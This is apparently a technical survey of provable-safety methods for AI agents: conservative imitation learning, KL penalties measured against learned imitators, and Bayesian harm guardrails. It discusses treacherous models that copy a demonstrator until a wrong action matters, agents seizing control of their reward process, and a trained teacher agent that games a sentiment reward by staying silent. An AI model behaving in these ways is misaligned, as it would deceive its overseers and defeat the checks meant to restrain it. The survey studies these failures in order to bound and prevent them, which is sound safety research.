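The heaviest model always passes the test in step 1, and at most 1/α models can pass. A smaller α lets more models pass, so the imitator asks more often.

Suppose the help desk imitator has two models of its demonstrator. *Lax* has a weight of 0.9 and assigns a probability of 1% to closing tickets unread, while *strict* has a weight of 0.1 and assigns it zero. With α = 0.001, the imitator keeps both models. The last column assumes that *lax* is the true model.

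| Action | Lax | Strict | Imitator acts alone | Total, including questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tickets in order | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.677 |
| Reply with stock text | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.322 |
| Close every ticket unread | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.89, so the imitator asks 11% of the time. It never closes tickets unread on its own while *strict* is still plausible. If it asks and sees the demonstrator close tickets unread, that one observation rules out *strict*. The imitator then follows *lax* and closes tickets unread 1% of the time.

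The pessimistic agent, which inspired this design, can repeat a mentor's mistake any number of times, whereas the imitator repeats it about as often as the demonstrator would. But the imitator isn't designed to do better than its demonstrator. The main reason Cohen and Hutter gave for preferring the pessimistic agent to an imitator was the hope that it would outperform some mentors.

### The five theorems

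Let A be the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true demonstrator-model, which must be on the list. All but the second of the theorems depend on one constant,

S = A·(24/w + 12)/α³.

Cohen and colleagues prove the following, where the last three results require α to be smaller than w if they are to be useful:

1. The sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most S on average.
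2. The imitator keeps the true model at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w.
3. If it does, its own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. Add up the gaps between the two over all actions at each step, and cube the result. The sum of these cubes over all steps is at most S/(1 − α/w) on average.
4. Under the same condition, KL(imitator‖demonstrator) over the first t steps is at most S^(1/3)·t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).
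5. Suppose the demonstrator, acting alone for t steps, would cause some event with probability p. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, and that the imitator always keeps the true model, is at most t²S/(27·(ln z − ln ln(1 + z))³), where z = (t²S/(27p))^(1/3).

Theorems 4 and 5 also assume fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether a past action came from the imitator or the demonstrator.

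The second theorem follows from the fair-bet argument used for the pessimistic agent, applied to the inverse of the true model's weight. In the example, the imitator has at most about a 0.1% chance of ever dropping *lax*.

To prove the first theorem, Cohen and colleagues show that a weighted average of the heaviest models predicts the demonstrator with a finite total squared error. The average stays accurate when one model is removed, so that model must itself be accurate unless its share of the weight was tiny. The test in step 1 excludes models with tiny shares, so the squared disagreement among the remaining models has a finite sum over the steps at which the demonstrator acts. Because the demonstrator acts only with probability θ, each squared term is multiplied by θ and becomes a cube.

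The third theorem then follows. When the imitator keeps the true model, its own probability for each action is at most the demonstrator's, so the gaps between them add up to θ.

In the example, S is about 116 billion. An imitator that asked at every step would add 1 to the sum each time, so the first theorem allows 116 billion consecutive questions, or 3,700 years of them at one per second. The limit on KL divergence also takes about that long to fall below one nat per step. The imitator in the example stops asking once it has seen the demonstrator close a ticket unread, which takes at most 100 questions on average. Its sum of θ³ averages at most about 1.2. The theorem's bound is much larger because it covers every list of models with the same w, including much harder ones. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on α³ could be improved.

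### From one step to a lifetime

The imitator's harm bound comes from a limit on density ratios at each step. Write d(a) for the demonstrator's probability of action a. While the imitator keeps the true model, it takes a on its own with probability at most d(a), because it uses the lowest probability in the set. It also asks with probability θ, and the demonstrator then chooses a with probability d(a). The total is therefore at most

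(1 + θ)·d(a).

The help desk imitator reaches this limit for stock replies, which it gives with probability 0.322, or 1.11 times the demonstrator's 0.29. Its cap is relative to the demonstrator, whereas a quantilizer with a learned base has a cap relative to a fitted model. The imitator's fitting errors therefore can't make an action more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator never takes has probability zero.

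Over many steps, however, the factors multiply. The demonstrator has about a 2 in 100 billion chance of giving 20 stock replies in a row. The imitator is about eight times as likely to do so, because 1.11 to the power of 20 is about 8.

The product would stay below a constant if the query probabilities themselves had a finite sum. For example, if θ were 1/t² at step t, the product would never exceed 3.7. A finite sum of cubes is a much weaker condition. If θ is 1/√t, the cubes add up to 2.6, yet the imitator never stops asking. After 10,000 steps it has asked about 199 times on average, and the product is about 10^84.

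Few events can become 10^84 times as likely. At each step, the factor averages 1 over the demonstrator's own choices, because some actions gain only the probability that other actions lose. An event gets the full factor only if it consists almost entirely of actions that gain probability. But the designers don't know which events are harmful, so the theorem has to cover all events, including these.

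The first theorem is also only an average over possible histories. An unlikely event might consist precisely of those histories in which the imitator goes on asking for unusually long. Cohen and colleagues allow for this and obtain an inequality for x, the imitator's probability in Theorem 5:

x·exp(−(t²S/x)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

This limits x to less than 1 only if p is smaller than exp(−(t²S)^(1/3)). For a run of 1,000 steps with the S from the example, p has to be below about 10^−212,000. The theorem gives no information about a one-in-a-million catastrophe, or any other risk people could estimate from experience.

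For short runs, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. Since θ is never more than 1, each step at most doubles the probability of any history. Over 1,000 steps the factor is at most 2^1000, or about 10^301, so an event with a probability below 10^−303 under the demonstrator has at most a 1% chance under the imitator, plus the small chance that the imitator drops the true model. The printed theorem improves on this only after about 350 billion steps. It does establish that the imitator's probability of an event tends to zero as the demonstrator's does, however bad the event is. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with earlier imitation theorems, which assume bounded losses.

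### A travel agency with three clients

The paper's simulation is far more encouraging. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she sends colleagues four yes-or-no instructions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. Three clients with four features each give 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator.

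A client leaves if the recommendations become 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own, or if a feature that the client always wants is ever missing. Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator with α = 10^−14 for 32,768 steps, with 20 random seeds. It asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

Most of those steps required no decision. A request arrives on three eighths of them, or about 12,300 times per run, and every model correctly predicts that the demonstrator will do nothing on the others. The imitator therefore queried the demonstrator on about 4% of the requests it received. With no losses in twenty runs, the chance of losing a client could still be as high as 14% per run, at 95% confidence.

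One run shows how cautious the imitator is. After 1,000 steps, it assigned a probability of 0.111 to one combination for the second client, when the true probability was 0.222. The lower figure came from a model with a weight of about one in four million, which was still far above the cut-off.

If the models all start with equal weight, the second theorem implies that the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most about five in a billion. The first theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is 2 × 10^50, but each run had only about 487 questions. The simulation suggests that the algorithm can do much better than its theorems guarantee. However, it's an easy case, because the true demonstrator is on the list by construction and the imitator can learn each of the twelve features separately.

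### Models that err on purpose

Cohen also presented the imitator in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), which suggests it as a way to limit the damage from a model with aims of its own. Such a model, which researchers call treacherous, might copy the demonstrator perfectly until a wrong action would matter most. If one honest model in the imitator's set gives that action zero probability, the imitator won't take it without asking, however many treacherous models give it a high probability.

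This approach can require many questions. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes N models and N potentially catastrophic decisions. On one decision, which nobody knows in advance, every model except the true one outputs the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false model differs from the rest. The imitator has to ask every time because one model always differs and it can't tell whether that model is the true one. With equal prior weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

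Cohen agreed and added that the bound he had proved was worse. Since α must be well below w, S grows as the fourth power of 1/w. With 1,000 equally weighted models, two actions and a 1% chance of dropping the true model, S is about 5 × 10^19, while Christiano's example requires about 1,000 questions.

Cohen and colleagues suggest the same remedy as for the pessimistic agent, letting the demonstrator act alone at first. Suppose w is one in a million and every observed action halves the false models' total weight. After 20 actions, the true model has about half the total weight. Designers who accept a 1% chance of dropping the true model can then raise α from 10^−8 to 0.005, and with three actions S falls from about 10^32 to 1.4 billion. The remedy doesn't work if false models drop out one at a time, as in Christiano's example.

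Cohen thinks ordinary false models would drop out quickly, because at least half of them would fail to predict even one paragraph of text. That leaves the treacherous models, which can predict correctly for any length of time before deviating. The number of questions the imitator asks then depends on their weight relative to the true model's. Cohen expects an honest model to be simpler, because a treacherous one must compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. Christiano replies that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, as when a short program generates a longer one and runs it. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the treacherous model would then have about 10^30 times the honest one's weight.

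Kosoy sketched a rule that requires fewer questions when there are two possible actions and every model is deterministic. Designers need a lower limit δ on the true model's prior weight and an upper limit ε on the total weight of treacherous models. The agent takes an action if the models that predict it outweigh the models that predict the other action by more than ε, or if all remaining models predict it. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each one removes at least one model, and at most about ε/δ treacherous models have enough weight to matter. The agent therefore asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total. Christiano accepted this for deterministic demonstrators but thought that ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more, in which case the rule would not help.

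Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, later examined six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause extinction, including one by Christiano from 2016 and one about deceptive models. They explain why they think all six are flawed. Even if they are right, their judgement is about how likely treacherous models are and would not reduce the number of questions in the theorem.

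### When the list leaves out the demonstrator

The theorems assume realizability, which Cohen and colleagues call a main weakness because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. In theory, the list could contain every policy that a program can compute in linear time, which would keep the imitator computable. michaelcohen adds that an imitator can be larger than the demonstrator it models. It therefore avoids the problem of the pessimistic agent, which has to model a world that contains its own computer. But a larger imitator still doesn't give designers an exact model of a person.

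Without an exact model in the set, the problem with a learned base can return, because taking the minimum removes an error only if at least one model doesn't share it. A typical neural network that predicts actions gives each of them at least a tiny probability. Suppose the demonstrator never closes tickets unread, but every network in the set gives that action a probability of at least one in 10,000. The minimum is then also at least one in 10,000, so the imitator will sometimes close tickets unread without asking.

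Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best model on the list rarely causes it, but they leave this as an open problem. Even with such a theorem, designers would still need to know how often the best model causes the event.

Designers should set α a few orders of magnitude below w, but as with the pessimistic agent's β, they have to choose it without knowing w. If they set α above w, the second theorem does not guarantee that the true model stays in the set. If they reduce α tenfold to be safe, S grows a thousandfold. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w.

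### A demonstrator who is always available

The imitator asks less and less often, but the theorems allow it to keep asking forever. Someone must therefore remain available to act, and the bounds don't cover what happens if nobody answers. Christiano asks whether it is safe for many such systems to become uncertain at once and all stop to wait for people.

The demonstrator's behaviour may change over time, provided that the true model includes the change, but it must not depend on how often the imitator has asked. A supervisor who is careful when making every decision but careless when asked only twice a month violates the fairness condition. The guarantee then compares the imitator with how the supervisor would act when making every decision, although the answers the imitator receives are careless.

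### Versions that a computer can run

An exact imitator has to run every model in its set before each action, and with α = 0.001 there can be up to 1,000 of them. Christiano expects efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so a method that runs many would need much more compute. An approximation that needs less compute is to train a few imitators and ask the demonstrator whenever they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Menda and colleagues, who combined this kind of check with a limit on how far the imitator's action could deviate from the demonstrator's and found that the imitator became more robust. But a few trained networks may all be wrong in the same way.

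*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar rule to complete outputs from several existing generative models. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models are to produce it. In the simplest setting, the algorithm makes one attempt and compares the output's lowest probability across the models with its average. With the two help desk models, it would give exactly the probabilities in the "Imitator acts alone" column and would abstain 11% of the time instead of asking.

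The method needs only some models that are safe on the current prompt, not one that matches a demonstrator exactly. It doesn't learn from a demonstrator when it abstains, so disagreements don't become rarer over time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may have very little overlap in their likely outputs. If the overlap is 0.001, the method abstains 99.9% of the time with one attempt. With 1,000 attempts it still abstains 37% of the time, and its guarantee allows up to 1,000 times the risk of the safest models.

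*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, that abstains less often. When every attempt fails, one version of the algorithm has a 50% chance of returning one of the outputs it has just rejected. With the two help desk models and a single attempt, it would close tickets unread 0.25% of the time, although *strict* gives that action zero probability. If *strict* is the true model, the imitator's cap of 1 + θ no longer holds.

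## KL penalties measured against a learned imitator

The conservative imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does not try to do better than its demonstrator. Developers who want an agent to do better usually train an ordinary imitator on records of human behaviour, then let the agent maximize a proxy utility while limiting its KL divergence from that imitator. Cohen and colleagues show in their 2024 paper on KL penalties, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, that this limit can fail to restrain the agent, however safely the demonstrator behaved and however much data the imitator learned from.

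### Two small distances and an infinite one

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the agent's distance from the trusted policy is at most its distance from the base plus the base's distance from the trusted policy. KL divergence does not obey this inequality, as Cohen and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose the trusted policy never produces heads, a base trained to imitate it produces heads 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the base exactly. Then KL(trusted‖base) is 0.005 nats and KL(agent‖base) is zero, but KL(agent‖trusted) is infinite, as it would be if the base gave heads any nonzero probability.

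Training a base shrinks KL(trusted‖base), and a penalty on the agent limits KL(agent‖base). Neither of them limits KL(agent‖trusted).

An agent that copies the base produces heads only one time in 200. But an agent whose proxy utility rewards heads can produce them every time with a KL divergence from the base of ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats, which is well within a limit of 10. In general, forcing a behaviour that has probability p under the base takes a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats. The protection from a KL penalty therefore depends on how much probability a learned base assigns to things the demonstrator would never do.

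### An imitator that considers every program

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator whose hypotheses are all the programs that read the history so far and output a probability for each possible next action. A program of n bits gets an initial weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' probabilities. Ray Solomonoff developed this method in the 1960s. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

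The theorem measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. If x is an event, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the histories in which x happens.

People take the first k actions, and then the agent takes over. The imitator keeps predicting and treats the agent's actions as further evidence about the demonstrator. Language models similarly predict the next word from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

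### The theorem on novel situations

Suppose an event E happens for the first time. Let U be the proxy utility of a complete history, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let v be any number below the highest expected U that the agent can achieve from this point, according to its own model of the world. Then some policy has an expected U above v and satisfies

KL(policy‖imitator) < ln 2 · (K(E) + K(U) + K(v·h) + d).

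Here h is the probability that the agent's world-model gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers a fixed amount of code. The KL divergence covers the rest of the agent's life, under whichever observations make it largest. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it, which roughly doubles the bound, but the proof supports the smaller one.)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator is. The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal proxy utility is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume. They have in mind an agent that could secure maximal reward permanently by taking control of the process that sets its reward. If strategies like this are the only way to get near-maximal reward, a KL limit that allows near-optimal policies also allows a catastrophe.

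### Every hypothesis has a twin

The proof pairs each of the imitator's programs with a twin. Suppose the help desk imitator has observed a person handle 999,999 tickets, and E is the arrival of ticket number 1,000,000.

1. Take any program that predicts the person. Its twin makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, it predicts the actions of a policy that scores above v, such as closing every ticket unread.
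2. The twin consists of the original program plus code that recognizes E, computes U and searches for a policy that passes the threshold. This adds at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in brackets in the theorem.
3. The twin's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Both programs make identical predictions for the first 999,999 tickets, so the evidence changes their weights by the same factor and leaves the ratio as it was.
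5. When ticket 1,000,000 arrives, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same policy.
6. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it. The density ratio is at most 2^Δ, so its average logarithm is at most Δ·ln 2.

If Δ is 100 bits, the agent can close every ticket unread from then on and add at most 69 nats of KL divergence, whether it handles a thousand more tickets or a billion. If the base instead gave each ticket an independent 1% chance of being closed unread, a thousand tickets would add 4,605 nats. The Solomonoff imitator gives a lower total because each unread closing raises the weight of the twins, so the imitator soon predicts the next unread closing with high probability.

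A budget below 69 nats does not rule out the plan either, because the agent can choose at random, once, between following the plan and copying the imitator. KL is convex, so the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at most the plan's divergence multiplied by the probability of choosing the plan. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can follow the plan at least 14% of the time. Even if the search code brings Δ to 1,000 bits, the agent can follow it at least 1.4% of the time.

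Other limits restrict the plan more tightly in this example. Suppose the imitator gives the plan a probability of exactly 2^−100. A chi-squared limit of 22,025, which is the chi-squared divergence of a quantilizer with a KL divergence of 10 nats, then allows the plan about once in eight trillion times. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole policies would follow the plan at most 100 times as often as the imitator. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the imitator's probability, which could be much higher.

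The theorem also strengthens the objection that quantilizing amounts to restricting a maximizer's output to a few bits. That objection holds only if the base distribution makes every short strategy reasonably likely, and a Solomonoff model of a person nearly does so whenever something simple happens for the first time.

The pessimistic agent's safety proof uses a similar twin. That agent plans for the worst plausible model, so the twin makes it more cautious. By contrast, an imitator that averages its models gives the twins' predictions a small probability, which an optimizer can exploit.

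### Why more data barely helps

More data makes the imitator a better predictor of the person, but no data from before E can distinguish a program from its twin. More data helps only because simple events happen and stop being new. After a million tickets, for example, the arrival of the first seven-digit ticket number is no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step T arrives", because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

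Some of those steps are too far in the future to matter, but ordinary round numbers also have short descriptions. Describing "ticket number 2^n" takes about log₂(n) bits plus a constant, and the next such ticket always arrives by the time the number of tickets has doubled. Going from a million recorded tickets (about 2^20) to a trillion (about 2^40) adds only about one bit to the description. If its task is not urgent, the agent can copy the imitator until the event, which adds no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget.

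More data can increase the threshold term K(v·h), because longer histories have lower probabilities, although Cohen and colleagues say the only effect of more data is that new events become more complex. If h is 2^−n, it takes about log₂(n) bits to state n and about 7 more to bring v within 1% of the maximum. If each ticket adds one bit of surprise, going from a million tickets to a trillion adds about 20 bits to this term. A million times as much data then raises the theorem's bound by only about 15 nats in all.

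### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether something similar happens with a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

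The researchers first tried a KL penalty of constant strength, as language-model developers do. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never got started. They then designed a network that keeps to a fixed KL budget for the episode and sets how much of the remainder to use on each token. They gave three agents a budget of 20 nats and four a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

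The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many short empty turns fit into an episode. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns a perfect 1, while an empty one takes 8. An episode then has room for 6 ordinary exchanges, worth 6 in total, or 32 empty ones, worth 16.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, an agent could use enough of it early on to establish the silence, after which staying silent added very little KL divergence. In the published example, the agent also used some of its budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. An agent with 10 nats could not force complete silence, but it used almost all of its budget moving towards it.

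OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the model favoured the less optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher is better | Less optimized teacher is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
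| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the KL per token.

### What the experiment leaves untested

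The results show that a small KL budget can allow a large and lasting change towards simple behaviour. That behaviour, silence, is simple whatever the reward is, so the results do not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions because a short program can search for them. The experiment also included no catastrophe and no deliberately introduced unprecedented event.

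There is also no trusted policy to compare the agents with. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing. They infer that the agents kept within 10 nats of the model are probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced its training data. But they did not examine the data. Web text may contain many broken transcripts with blank turns. If so, the model may have learned its data correctly, and the data were a poor guide to how teachers behave.

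They also think the result helps explain a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that true reward rises and then falls as a model moves away from its base.

### Whether real networks favour short programs

No real model considers every program, so the theorem applies to language models only if they also give simple behaviour the minimum probability that the twin argument needs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite research suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that training a language model amounts to computing an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. Part of their theorem is that this approximation never gives a text more probability than the prior does. That part sets a maximum probability rather than a minimum, so it does not extend the twin argument to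 language models.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) doubts that the theory can explain why networks generalize. Any predictor favours whatever is short in some description language, so identifying a network's particular bias towards simplicity only begins the explanation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction.

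The danger arises if, in a new situation, the base model gives some harmful, high-scoring behaviour a probability that isn't too small and keeps predicting that behaviour once it has begun. This doesn't require full Solomonoff induction. Mixtral did both with silence, which was bad teaching but not catastrophic. It is unclear whether today's much stronger models would do the same with a complicated harmful plan, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a stronger model.

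### KL penalties in later training runs

Later papers have studied KL penalties in language-model training, but they mostly look at lost quality and variety rather than severe harm.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports a dilemma similar to the one that led Cohen and colleagues to abandon a constant penalty. The task was to write good responses that also satisfy explicit constraints. At the highest of seven penalty strengths between 0 and 0.05, response quality matched the base model's 3.98, but the score for satisfying constraints rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. The paper's own method, CALIF, scored 28.78 on constraints with a quality of 4.01, so the task did not force that trade-off. CALIF also worked without an explicit KL penalty.

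*ARMOR* (2026) tracks KL in both directions during training. Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced KL(agent‖base), the direction it targets, but KL(base‖agent) fell much more slowly. *ARMOR* attributes this to the agent concentrating on a few of the base's ways of reasoning and dropping others that would have been useful. The silent teacher is an extreme case, dropping nearly everything the base would normally say.

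Researchers disagree about what causes this narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts it when the penalty is weak and the model cannot represent the ideal policy, because any advantage in reward then outweighs closeness to the base. Either could explain why the teacher settled on one behaviour, but neither explains why silence added so few nats of KL divergence, which depends on the base's probabilities.

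*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes using a pessimistic reward model instead of a KL penalty. The penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but worsened them with a pessimistic one, where it excluded some good policies far from the base. Designers who drop the penalty no longer depend on a learned base, but they depend more on the learned reward model.

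### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but measuring it from the conservative imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its most heavily weighted models assigns to it. If the true model of the demonstrator is among them, this base never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Replacing the demonstrator's probabilities with smaller ones can only raise the density ratios, so

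KL(agent‖base) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator).

Any agent within 10 nats of this base is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. An agent with a finite KL budget cannot take an action that the demonstrator never takes, because that action has zero probability under the base.

Averaging the *lax* and *strict* models of the help desk, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, gives closing a ticket unread a probability of 0.009, so forcing it incurs a KL penalty of 4.7 nats. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities gives zero, so no finite KL budget allows it. The number of twins in the set makes no difference as long as the true model is also in it.

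This restores the guarantee that designers would have with a trusted base, but it has the same weaknesses. For example, a KL budget of 10 nats can still allow the probability of a catastrophe to rise from one in a million to 76%.

The true model also has to stay in the set while the agent acts. The printed definition updates the weights on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. But the theorem guaranteeing that the true model stays in the set assumes the demonstrator took those actions, so an agent that behaved very differently could push the true model out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's original imitator avoids this by learning only from the demonstrator's actions, and the remedy needs the same rule.

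The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to refuse to act. When each action is given the lower of its probabilities under *lax* and *strict*, the total is only 0.89, so an agent that always chooses an action is at least ln(1/0.89), or 0.12 nats, from the base at every step. If the disagreement continues, the agent uses up a budget of 10 nats in about 85 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose, and ideally ask the demonstrator instead. Designers can give unfinished runs a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

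They expect questions to become rarer because the cubes of the imitator's query probabilities have a finite sum. However, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum is finite for an imitator that asks with exactly the leftover probability. An optimizer may ask less often and therefore learn more slowly, so the limit would need a new proof for an optimizer.

### Approximations and alternatives

Nobody knows how to compute this base efficiently, even approximately, which Cohen and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their work. An ensemble of trained models might stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The consensus sampler of Kalai and colleagues, in its simplest setting, uses the minimum over a few existing models, and they tested it on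 synthetic distributions and image generation. But the sampler does not optimize a proxy utility, so these experiments do not test the remedy.

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar guarantee without a KL limit. Their agent's world-models include the possibility that an unprecedented event brings a reward of −L forever. Let E be the event that someone takes an action that every mentor gives zero probability. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the agent never takes such an action.

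This works best if the mentors are short programs, because E then has a short description. On average, the agent defers at most L·ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) times because its predicted value is too low, where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount per step. With L = 2^20, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^−100, this limit is about 7 billion. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles both the required L and the limit. A human mentor would probably need a very long description. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments.

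A commenter on a forum post about the work of Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People could reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps they would never take. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do what the demonstrator would do one time in 22,000. The result may be far better than the demonstrator's usual work, but the agent would not reliably produce a cure that people would find much less often than that.

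Another comment compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool an image classifier. It suggests limiting KL at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. Summarizing never increases KL, so a separate limit on the summary helps only if it is smaller than the limit on the full text. For example, the limit could be 10 nats for the teacher's wording but 0.1 for whether it speaks at all. If the base stays silent in one episode in 22,000, then under the smaller limit the teacher could be silent in at most about 2% of episodes. The base's probability of silence would still come from a learned model, so an error in it would change how much protection the smaller limit gives.

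## Bounds when no single model is trusted

Designers who do not fully trust any distribution can still prove a bound if they have several theories of the world, several generative models, or records of past outcomes.

### A guardrail that considers every theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the action if the risk looks too high. The guardrail puts an upper limit on the probability of harm itself, rather than measuring how far the agent departs from a base distribution.

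The problem is like consulting a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, when one member is right but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one who is right may lose. If the designer always acts on the highest harm probability that any member predicts, the estimate is never too low, but one implausible theory can block every action. The bound therefore takes each theory's plausibility into account.

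Harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory gives its probability for any proposed action. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true harm probability ≤ max over theories of (posterior weight × predicted harm) / (δ·w).

By the fair-bet argument used for the pessimistic agent, the true theory's posterior weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ·w. If it never does, the true theory's entry in the maximum is at least the true harm probability, and so is the maximum itself, since the other theories can only raise it.

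The true theory's weight can fall almost that far. Suppose its prior weight is 0.1 and it gives a particular first observation a 5% chance, while its only rival predicts that observation with certainty. After that, the two theories make identical predictions. If the observation occurs, as it does 5% of the time, the true theory's weight drops to 0.0055 and stays there, just above the limit of 0.005 for δ = 0.05.

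### When the bound exceeds one

Suppose the help desk agent plans to email every customer a link to their ticket history. Harm here means that private data reaches the wrong person. With w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the divisor in the bound is 0.005.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Weight × harm / 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links are private | 0.90 | 0.01% | 0.018 |
| Customers forward some links | 0.09 | 1% | 0.18 |
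| Anyone can open the links | 0.01 | 60% | 1.2 |

The bound is 1.2, which gives no information. The average prediction, weighted by the posterior, is only 0.7%.

The leading theory contributes to the problem along with the unlikely third theory, because dividing by 0.005 multiplies the leading theory's prediction by 180. The bound would therefore exceed 1 whenever that theory predicted a harm probability above about 0.6%. More evidence can make the bound worse. As the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1, the bound approaches 200 times the true harm probability, although little uncertainty then remains about which theory is right.

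Bengio and colleagues also prove a sharper version, which uses the conservative imitator's test to drop theories with too little weight. If the test's cut-off α is below δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds the highest harm probability that any remaining theory predicts.

With α = 0.004, all three theories pass and the bound is 60%. If further evidence lowers the third theory's weight to 0.003, it drops out and the bound falls to 1%, while the first version still gives 36%. As with the imitator, the designer has to choose α without knowing w. The sharper version is also harder to compute, because approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

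The bound is simpler if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories predict the same distribution. After some finite number of observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory, so the bound does not require dividing by δ·w. But the theorem does not specify how many observations this takes, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce independent observations.

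### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden vector determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible vectors. If a reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps.

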